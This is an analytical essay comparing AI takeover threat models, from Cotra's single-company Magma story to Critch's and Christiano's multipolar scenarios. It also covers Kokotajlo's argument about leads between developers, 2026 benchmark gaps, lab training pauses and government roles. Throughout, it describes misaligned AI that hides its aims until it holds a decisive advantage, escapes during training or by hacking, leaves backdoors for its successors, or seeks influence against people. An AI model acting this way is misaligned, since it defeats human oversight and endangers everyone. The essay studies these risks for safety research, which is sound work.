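Critch is the main structural critic, though he couldn't have been replying to Cotra, since his post appeared sixteen months before her story. He objected to where researchers who worry about extinction put their effort. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* calls wars and economies the relatively obvious examples of RAAPs, suggests there may be many others, and asks for more research on them. Critch had already argued for studying settings with many AI systems and many people in charge of them, but he hadn't given any concrete extinction scenarios. The post supplied them with the Production Web and the flash war.

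The term single-single alignment helps explain his point. It means alignment between one AI system and the one person or organisation it works for, which is Magma's problem with Alex. Suppose Magma and all its competitors solve it. Each company's AI now does what that company wants, but the companies still want different things, and each loses business if it moves more slowly than the others. Similarly, two armies with perfectly obedient AI can still fight a war that neither wanted. A story with one company and one model can't show this, because the model has no equals to trade or fight with. Solving single-single alignment might even make companies move faster, since they will hand more work to AI they can trust.

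*Threat Model Literature Review*, which DeepMind researchers published in November 2022, includes the main objection. Commenters on Critch's post thought that failures like the Production Web would no longer threaten humanity's existence once single-single alignment was solved. A company's owners presumably don't want to run out of oxygen, and they could tell an obedient AI to prevent it. Critch said in the comments that he saw the central problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that both alignment and cooperation would be important.

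That is more modest than predicting that competition would destroy a world of obedient machines. The Production Web doesn't establish the stronger claim either, because its companies are misaligned as well as competitive, pursuing an opaque objective left over from early training. A reader can't tell from the story whether competition or misalignment caused the harm.

Critch gave a clearer example later, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He expects industries to gradually automate until, together, they can sustain an economy without people, most likely between 2030 and 2040. He expects this to end in extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful group of people will accept it. An AI that faithfully obeyed those people would help bring it about.

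### Rivals as a missing defence

In the single-developer stories, a misaligned AI hides its aims while it is weak and acts openly once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority over everyone else to take control whatever they do. Pluralists doubt that any AI will gain that advantage. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all very unequal, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. If AI follows the same pattern, even the strongest system will have to deal with others that can resist it together.

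A strong AI may also have little reason to fight. War destroys resources and can end in defeat, so an AI that wants more of something could often do better by trading for it within the law. If people are weak, a war against them is easier to win, but the AI also gains less by winning because they are not much of a threat.

The comparison with wealth and revenue is at most weak evidence. Those figures come from a world in which laws and rival states stop anyone from seizing the rest. Some groups have also followed the rules until they were strong enough to ignore them, then staged revolutions or coups. An attacker may need much less than 80% of the world's power if attacking is far easier than defending.

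*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds technology research, makes a more cautious complaint. It looks at forecasts that something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) will arrive within two to five years, and says most of them end with one centre of power. In the hopeful forecasts, AI companies work closely with a government or are nationalised, and in the frightening ones, a single AI escapes human control.

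The essay's author thinks people often favour the hopeful version because it looks safe, and overlook its dangers. Whoever controls the only powerful AI could lock in their own values permanently, and ruthless people would compete for that control. A single organisation would also do less than a whole industry to find faults in its systems by attacking them, so a deceptive AI might fool it more easily. Rival states that expected one project to take over the world might attack it first. In Cotra's story, by contrast, Magma's data centre comes to hold a civilisation more advanced than the human one, and no government tries to seize or bomb it.

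The author also lists the dangers of a multipolar world, including the spread of AI-assisted bioweapons and a constant risk that some AI will attempt a takeover. The author wants people to examine such a world more closely, but doesn't argue that it is safer or more likely, and points out that there are few coherent visions of it. One is Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's idea that many specialised systems could together do everything a general AI would. Cotra mentions the same idea as an example of what her story leaves out.

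Whether rivals could stop a takeover depends partly on how quickly AI can improve itself. If a developer has a six-month lead and its AI doubles in capability every month, the AI will have doubled six times by the time the next developer reaches its starting point, making it 64 times as capable as that developer's AI. If each doubling takes six months, it will be only twice as capable. That might not be enough against several rivals who join forces, as states have often done against a neighbour that none of them could have beaten alone.

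Having many AIs would have mixed effects on safety. If the first powerful AI turns out badly but can't take over, people can learn from it and do better with the next one, a chance Magma never gets with Alex. But competition may favour AIs that devote no resources to human welfare, so that systems which start out aligned gradually change or are outcompeted. Defences that stop a misaligned AI from seizing power would also stop an aligned AI from disarming misaligned rivals. Both complaints could therefore be partly right, because rivals might make a sudden takeover by one AI less likely and a slow loss of control more likely.

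### Geopolitics and the "hot mess"

In another essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, and that the copies could then set up a headquarters out of human reach. One critic, who took 2036 as the date for this scenario, complained that it left out geopolitics and asked what the United States and China would be doing in the meantime. The US was already restricting China's access to advanced computer chips in 2022.

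At 2021 prices, the training run that Karnofsky assumed would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Prices should fall a lot by 2036, but such a large project would probably still attract government money and control. Copies of the AI might then work on drones, mines and surveillance before scientific research. A country in second place would have little time for safety. Governments might even build the AI headquarters themselves, as a secret laboratory with its own power supply and protection against missiles. So geopolitics doesn't necessarily protect anyone from a takeover, which the critic still found plausible, but it affects who builds the AI, what they train it to do and where they keep it.

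Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers companies, governments and voters together in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He describes several ways AI could turn out very badly over the next decade or so. People might use it to cause a catastrophe, or it might escape their control. A few people might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might come to dominate democratic ones. If things do go badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures adding up, rather than any single one. He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

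In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. This slows data centre construction, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. China moves away from releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

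This plot contains much of what Cotra's leaves out, but it ends in a confrontation between states and not necessarily in AI takeover. Barak is guessing about a wider range of disasters than Cotra is. He also uses "hot mess" as a catch-all category, so it is more likely to cover whatever happens. He gives no probability for a hot mess, and he thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well.

Barak also compares Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, until one deliberately misaligns its successor. He doubts that either will happen, but finds *AI 2027* much more realistic. It relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of systems inside believable companies and government bodies. *AI 2027* also concentrates on one leading company, so Barak's objection to the Sable story seems to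 be more about the lack of institutions around the developer than the lack of other developers.

Barak's practical worry is that protecting against one disaster can make another more likely. If only governments and trusted companies have the best AI, terrorists can't misuse it as easily, but a small group can concentrate power more easily. Wider access has the opposite effects. Barak leans towards wider access, with narrow restrictions for specific, measurable risks. (OpenAI sells such access, although he writes that his opinions are his own.) People who know only stories about one dangerous model will probably see the case for restriction more easily than the case against it.

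### How Cotra and Karnofsky defend the simple version

Cotra anticipated much of this. She calls her exact scenario very unlikely and says it isn't how she mainly expects transformative AI to arrive. But she expects a more realistic story to reach much the same main conclusion, unless the added detail changes one of her three assumptions: that companies race forward, that her training method is enough to produce transformative AI, and that safety efforts are naive.

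She fixed the first and third of these because, in her experience, people who ask about the likelihood of an AI takeover often end up discussing how society would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such dangerous systems at all. She set those questions aside to work out what would happen if nobody took more than the obvious precautions. Karnofsky was to relax the assumptions in later posts.

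She also wrote for particular readers. At least a few machine learning researchers had told her that they found this kind of scenario much more likely than she did, but thought the overall risk from power-seeking AI was much smaller. A story about a messier world would not have addressed the scenario they expected. She thought the discussion might move forward if she could convince them that the danger was high in that scenario.

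Her simplifications don't all exaggerate the danger. She grants that the story's speed makes it scarier than what she mainly expects, because researchers have less time to develop safer methods or experiment on weaker models. But she leaves out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which she considers plausible and which would increase the risk. In a slower takeoff, Magma would have used earlier models to speed up its research before Alex arrived, but she isn't convinced that this would make the situation much safer.

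Karnofsky's shorter defence is that focusing on one company, Magma, is convenient, since his advice to other companies would be much the same. But other developers affect that advice. He wants safe AI widely used across the economy, so that a misaligned AI trying to make money or gain influence has to compete with aligned ones. This works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones, and Magma would have to keep up as both improved. His plan therefore includes the defenders that pluralists say the single-developer story leaves out, but Magma has to create them. He also wants Magma to look for evidence of danger and use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere.

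However, advice that is sound for each company can produce a bad result when they all follow it. Suppose three companies each fear, as Magma does, that the others will be less careful. Each has a reason to deploy somewhat sooner than it would like, and each can take the others' haste as proof that its fear was justified. Studying one company shows why it would hurry, but not how soon all three end up deploying.

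### Three stories side by side

A comparison of Cotra's story with two of the multipolar ones shows more exactly what is missing.

| | Cotra's story | Production Web | Christiano's 2021 story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals | Put pressure on Magma but never act | Automate to keep up, or lose business | Investors fear missing out; the US and China race |
| Governments | Play no part in the plot | Fail to keep track of the companies; some loosen their rules to attract them | Make rules and treaties that work for years but that people don't understand |
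| Variety of AI systems | One model, with copies that can specialise | Separate systems in many companies and industries | Financial advisers, auditors, factories, drones and watchdogs |
| Point of no return | After deployment, once the copies could win | When people depend on the companies and can't shut them down | No clear moment; for a while people could stop, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant |
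| Remedy | Safer training, better tests and ways to slow down | Less competitive pressure, along with alignment | Alignment research and better oversight before events move too fast |

Governments are most active in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where they sign treaties against the worst offences and keep updating the rules on drones. But officials can predict whether a proposal would make the US less competitive, and they strongly prefer proposals that wouldn't. Some regulators adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists are promoting. Christiano's governments therefore face much the same pressure as his companies, and Cotra's story has nothing equivalent.

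Even so, competition is Cotra's main reason for thinking that companies might race forward, so critics go too far if they say she forgot it. The DeepMind reviewers note that this racing assumption generally explains why warnings and countermeasures fail in her story. She also describes a gradual loss of control, and without the uprising at the end, her story could pass for one of gradual failure. Magma's staff lose track of what the copies of Alex are doing, which is close to what happens in Christiano's economy, only faster and inside one company.

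The valid criticism is the narrower one that competition in Cotra's story never gets stronger or weaker in response to events. Suppose Magma catches Alex preparing to seize a data centre and publishes the evidence. Its rivals might find similar behaviour in their own models and slow down, or they might see a chance to overtake Magma. A government might close the data centre or take it over. In the story, Magma penalises Alex and carries on, because Cotra's assumptions require it.

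Cotra has reasons to expect something like this. Shutting Alex down could be extremely costly for a company with close competitors, and the evidence of danger might stay ambiguous. If researchers train away each bad behaviour and eventually stop finding new ones, optimists will conclude that the method works. Pessimists will reply that a model clever enough to anticipate the tests would look the same. Cotra thinks the two sides could argue like this for years. That may be true, but she chose the response in advance, so her story can't show how likely it is.

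The multipolar stories have a similar weakness. In the Production Web, firms and countries constantly respond to each other, but every response that matters increases the competitive pressure. Critch never lets a scandal or a disaster reduce it. Christiano's story allows more variation, since people respond to accidents with repairs that work for a time.

Cotra's claim that the story's realism matters only if it affects her three assumptions is also slightly too strong, as an exception in her footnote shows. If other developers had models almost as intelligent as Alex, people might be able to use those models to supervise it, even if companies were still racing, the training method still worked and safety efforts were still naive. She doubts this would be easy, and it is unclear how long people would have before the models became too capable to control. But the pluralist complaint is strongest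 here, because it challenges her conclusion without denying any of the three assumptions.

The structural complaint doesn't contradict her argument, which is about models that people have failed to align. She makes no claim about what would happen if everyone succeeded. Even if she is entirely right about Alex, competition could still be dangerous after the alignment problem is solved.

The choice of story matters most when people look for remedies. Cotra ends with questions mainly for AI companies and researchers, about which training methods would avoid the problem and which tests should reassure anyone. She also asks how people would know when to halt or slow AI development and how they would do it, but her story has no government or rival through which to explore an answer. Critch, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, wants to preserve industries that care for people,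 so that powerful businesses will have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive. A story about Magma alone seems unlikely to suggest that remedy.

### Where DeepMind's reviewers put the multi-agent stories

The DeepMind review compares ten threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It sorts them by technical cause and by the path to disaster. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which an AI exploits a flawed measure of success. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that works well in training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, explains these categories and the threat model the reviewers agreed on.

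Eight of the ten threat models, including Cotra's, reach disaster through misaligned AI that seeks power. Only the Production Web and Part I of Christiano's 2019 story come under "Interaction of Multiple Systems". Part II of Christiano's story also involves many AI systems, but the reviewers grouped it with Cotra's because its systems seek influence. Based on Christiano's later comments, they thought he had probably imagined power-seeking in Part I too, but they analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other threat models. So their categories don't neatly separate stories about one AI from stories about many.

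The reviewers found the Production Web plausible because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, giving fossil fuel companies as an example. They were less sure about Part I of Christiano's story, because people might go on finding acceptable ways to measure success if no AI is seeking power and progress is gradual. On Part II, they asked why people wouldn't regulate important infrastructure, for instance by keeping humans in charge of military decisions.

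They praised Cotra for being very clear about her assumptions and making a strong case under pessimistic but not implausible ones. They thought some of her details might be unnecessary, such as deploying a huge number of copies at once instead of in stages. Their summary mentions that she considers a single company training a single model, but they don't list this as a weakness. They were judging how well each threat model would help them choose alignment research projects, and warned readers not to treat their lists as an overall verdict. For that purpose, one AI model with a clearly described training method is probably easier to work with than a whole economy.

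Researchers were still making similar choices in 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind identify four areas of risk, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then focus on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey chapter, acknowledges that AI systems may collude or come into conflict even if each is aligned on its own. To limit its scope, it deals mainly with risks from single agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

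## Rival developers: would one company stay far enough ahead?

A takeover story can reasonably leave out rival developers if they are too far behind the leading company in capability to change the ending. If Magma has a two-year lead, the copies of Alex face nothing of comparable strength, and a story about Magma alone loses little. But several other companies are about to have their own Alex if Magma's lead is only two weeks.

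### What Magma's lead is for

Karnofsky gives Magma a comfortable lead of six months to two years. During that time, Magma can reduce the action risk from its own systems without adding much inaction risk from a less careful rival's systems. Once the lead runs out, every further month of caution increases the inaction risk.

The precautions Karnofsky recommends take time. He says Magma should test its systems, search for inputs that make them misbehave and close security holes, all far more thoroughly than making a useful product would justify. It should also move in small steps, so that it never has a poorly understood system vastly more powerful than the ones it already trusts. A careless company would skip most of this, arguing that its models weren't dangerous yet. Karnofsky gives the example that a model could then escape early and be clever enough to leave backdoors for its more advanced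 successors.

Caution therefore uses up the lead. If Magma starts with a one-year lead and spends eight months on testing, it has four months left when it deploys. Karnofsky hopes that deploying safe systems widely will allow time for another round of careful work.

Cotra noted that if Magma's lead is limited, shutting Alex down would probably just leave someone else to deploy a similar system. In her story, rivals have to be close enough behind Magma to make it hurry, but far enough behind to be absent when Alex's copies take over. Both can be true only if a short lead in time amounts to a very large lead in power.

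### How a short lead could be decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one developer could stay far enough ahead. He was answering people who expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in it and coalitions restraining the leader. He accepted the comparison but still estimated a chance of 30% or more that one project or AI would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

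Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. He compared countries using chess's Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been more than 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but one that did could have conquered them. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

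He then used a simple model to show how a project might get that far ahead. In the model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most secret innovations can use the most innovations in total, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. If having more innovations speeds up research, the gap widens.

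A company can stay far enough ahead only if its secrets last. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought an entire economy leaked much more than an AI project would. A leading company also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses.

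In the future Kokotajlo described, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and live on investment or government money. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50. The lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

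He also considered whether the followers could pool their research. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might itself gain the decisive advantage. This seems a weak defence of the single-developer story, since a coalition containing most of the world's developers would make a very different story from Magma's.

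### Followers speed up too

A few months later, Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He believed none of his commenters had caught the error, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast. In the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The follower has by then only reached the point where the leader sped up, so the gap has grown from three months of old-pace progress to 30.

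But the follower can now build the same kind of AI. If its research also becomes ten times as fast, it will make those 30 months of progress in three months. The leader's advantage in capability has grown tenfold, but its lead in time has not changed. The result is different if the follower never accelerates, or if both companies accelerate together because the new research tools are available to everyone.

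| When the follower speeds up | Gap at the start | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 3 | 30 | 57 | 57 months |
| Three months after the leader | 3 | 30 | 30 | 3 months |
| At the same moment | 3 | 3 | 3 | About 9 days |

*Gaps are in months of progress at the old pace.*

Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. In his analogy, public research is a strong wind blowing on both cars. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its lead in time gets much shorter as everything speeds up. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year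 lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. In the comments, he said the core argument of his original post had been overturned.

A short lead could still be dangerous. In the middle row of the table, a three-month lead keeps the follower 30 months of progress behind for as long as the new pace lasts. That is far short of the 30 years that Kokotajlo uses as a historical yardstick for conquest. But at 100 times the old pace, the same lead would equal 25 years of progress, which is close. So the speed of the takeoff matters at least as much as the length of the lead.

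Kokotajlo kept some of his original view. He still thought that a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past, because research would speed up more than spying and leaks, which depend on people and institutions. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

He also thought people had misunderstood what he feared. He imagined a company already captured by its own AIs taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against it. A lead over other developers would matter less in that case, because the contest would be for control of an institution already stronger than all of them. By the time of the review, the catastrophe he found most plausible was a version of Part II of Christiano's *What failure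 looks like*, in which many influence-seeking systems turn on people together.

### The gap between the leading companies

In 2026, the leading companies were too close together for any of them to resemble Karnofsky's Magma, at least in the models they released. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. On 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The table adds three earlier dates from Artificial Analysis's updates, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

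| Date in 2026 | First | Second | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | 1 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53 each) | | 0 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | 3 |

The tests changed between July and September and again in October, so the margins between models are more informative than the scores. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5's lead had shrunk from four points to one in about five weeks. Six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June. Its September results show a tie.

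Positions can also change quickly. On 27 October, Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50 points, eight behind the leader. Within three weeks, Google had taken first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, and then lost it to Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also overtook Gemini 4 Carbon.

A three-point margin can't be converted precisely into time, but OpenAI's best score rose five points between GPT-6 Astra, new in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At that rate, three points would take a month or two. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 has even this small lead only at its maximum effort setting, which is expensive. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62.

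The measured gap between developers also depends on the choice of tests. In October, Artificial Analysis placed Gemini 4 Argon well behind. That same week, it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the research group Epoch AI's own index, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The ability that matters for a takeover might be one that neither index measures well.

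### Models that anyone can download

Companies outside the leading group are further back. Open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are available to download, give some idea of how far. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay in days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

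Other methods give broadly similar answers. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models using data on the length of tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Its September report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put open models about 4.4 months behind. It also estimated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

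They may well not continue, because a follower can learn from what the leader has already shown to be possible, and there is less left to learn as the follower gets closer. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Still, Mozilla's estimates are direct evidence for the reply to Kokotajlo, since they show the followers accelerating, not just keeping pace.

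The gap looks larger on less familiar tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it relied on private test sets or held-out answers, and the best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to twelve. Open models' scores on public tests may have been inflated, perhaps because developers had more chance to prepare for those tests. The new index also included harder coding and science tasks, which might explain part of the wider gap.

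Gwern's Clippy and Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable both escape by hacking, so cybersecurity deserves separate attention. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 tasks, ranging from nontechnical work to expert-level attacks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, the open-weight lag was nearer seven months, though the institute considered this weaker evidence because the simulation covered fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the lag at six to ten months.

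In October, Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. A defender relying on open models could therefore face an attacker half a year ahead, the bottom of the range Karnofsky gave Magma.

A company needs computing power as well as a model's weights to rival the leader. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top. In a fast takeoff, a company with a comparable model but a hundredth of the leader's computing power would probably be a minor obstacle, and chip controls could leave Chinese developers even shorter of computing power.

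### What companies keep to themselves

These figures all compare released models, and release dates depend on more than capability. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, another finishes an equally good one in March, and both release in April. The public sees a tie, but the first company is two months ahead. It may have spent those months using its model to build the next one.

The true gap is roughly the public gap plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If a leading company tests its models internally for three months and Moonshot releases its own after one, Raschka's three-month gap becomes five months. These holding times are hypothetical, and we can't work out the real ones from public rankings.

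Companies also withhold some models from most customers for good reason. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, PYMNTS reported. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. A rival or government that judged OpenAI's hacking ability by its general releases could badly underestimate it. If companies become secretive, as Kokotajlo imagined, the rankings will become least reliable when a company's lead matters most.

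The companies' own reports give a partial picture of how much of their research AI does. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

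OpenAI counted completed tasks and Anthropic estimated who led the work, so the numbers cannot show which company is speeding up more. They do show that both companies handed much more research to AI within the same few months. That looks more like the two lower rows of the worked example than the top one, where the follower is left behind. Recreating Magma's position would take a much larger difference between the two companies, hidden from the public.

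### Would a company stop?

A company with close rivals is thought to have too much to lose by stopping. Cotra wrote that many AI safety researchers hoped companies would push ahead until they reached a "dangerous zone" and then pause and become more careful. She was substantially less optimistic because she expected a race.

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in a story about the company rewriting its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an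 order to halt.

These pauses contradict a literal reading of the assumption that companies race forward without pausing. Pausing is also a better response than Magma's, which is to penalise Alex for misbehaving and carry on. But the pauses were short, and the August one covered only part of OpenAI's training. About six weeks after the second pause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and took second place in the index. So a company with close competitors can stop for eleven days to repair its containment and stay competitive. Cotra's argument is about whether it would stop for long enough to solve alignment, which could take years.

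If one leading company stopped for six months while everyone else continued, Raschka's figures suggest that a model anyone can download would match its best released model after about three months. If all the leading companies stopped together, none would lose its place to another, but developers further back would still be catching up.

That may be why some companies have started to argue for slowing down collectively. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. The essay sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. The same week, PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* mentioned that Anthropic had "hit the brakes on its next model". Meanwhile, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity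 measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure is a sign of progress. OpenAI suggested that such figures could help developers pace the frontier.

This resembles Karnofsky's advice that Magma should argue for a general slowdown. Anthropic can follow that advice more easily because a general slowdown would leave it in first place. A company in third or fourth place would give up its chance to overtake, and it would want proof that the leaders had really slowed down. Perplexity figures that each company publishes about itself would not prove this.

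## Governments: who would step in, and would it help?

Governments are the obvious candidates to check whether AI companies have really slowed down. They can inspect a laboratory, sue its owners or send in soldiers. In Cotra's story, no government does any of this to Magma. The only government in her argument is a hypothetical authoritarian one that might race ahead, which gives Magma another reason to hurry.

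### Karnofsky's international agency

Karnofsky gave governments more to do in a second nearcast about Magma, also from 2022. It covers when to build and deploy powerful AI if nobody is sure how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He adds an imaginary International AI Agency, or IAIA, which tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and censures or shuts down dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky mostly pictures its power as informal. It has excellent staff, and governments respect its recommendations enough to follow them by default.

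He divides events into three phases, with blurry boundaries. In the first, nobody yet has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, protects its systems from theft, and looks for deals with competitors, such as giving them shares in Magma to give them less reason to race. It also publishes evidence about the danger, but tries not to release information that would mainly help careless developers catch up. IAIA monitors the companies, with their permission if IAIA is a nonprofit and with legal force if it is a regulator. It can endorse careful companies, which suppliers of computing power might then favour, and recommend penalties or closure for the others.

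The second phase begins when Magma has AI that is both transformative and aligned, but less careful developers may still deploy dangerous systems. Magma now uses its AI for the defensive purposes described in the first nearcast, such as patching security holes. IAIA might require other advanced systems to do as well on alignment tests as systems built with the best known methods. States that refused monitoring might lose access to some of Magma's products.

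Until the third phase, governments are mostly customers, partners or enforcers, with few aims of their own. By then, there is little risk anywhere from misaligned AI, and the main danger comes from people. Some governments may want to use obedient AI to seize power from others. IAIA might try to broker a peaceful settlement between them, and Magma might back a coalition that it considers beneficial.

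The plan could fail before then. Alignment methods might stop working on stronger systems, or careless developers might pull ahead. Dangerous AI might also do catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times its resources. In such cases, Karnofsky thinks IAIA might urge governments to suppress AI development around the world, if necessary by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. He can also imagine Magma and IAIA deploying AI as a last resort, despite a real risk that it was misaligned, if doing nothing seemed even more dangerous.

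All of this assumes that Magma and IAIA are doing their best for humanity, and that each believes this of the other. Karnofsky admits this is rosy, but thinks it helps show which strategies are available. With less trust, he says, Magma might avoid strategies that need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary.

This answers the complaint that Karnofsky forgot about governments. Assuming good intentions is also fair when advising a well-meaning company. As a forecast, though, it skips most of the difficulty by starting with an agency that has largely overcome it. Someone has to choose who runs the agency, states have to let foreigners inspect their best laboratories, and the strongest state has to obey if the agency tells it to stop. Karnofsky does mention an idea that needs less trust, building AI chips that let other parties monitor their use or even shut them down.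 But governments would still have to agree to use such chips.

Trust matters most for the military threat. IAIA's supporters might see bombing a dangerous AI project as law enforcement, while the country that owned the project might see its rivals destroying its best technology. That country wouldn't have Karnofsky's assurance that those rivals were the good actors.

### Brake, accelerator or source of conflict

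A fuller takeover story could give governments three roles. They could slow risky projects through regulation and treaties. They could speed up AI development by running national projects or by loosening their rules to attract industry, as some countries do in version 1c of Critch's Production Web. They could also come into conflict, if one state seems close to a decisive strategic advantage and another uses sabotage or a pre-emptive attack to stop it.

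The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team describes something similar in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In its "Off Switch and Halt" scenario, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them, perhaps for decades. In the "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. "Light-Touch" leaves AI companies mostly to themselves. The team rates four kinds of risk in each scenario:

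| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

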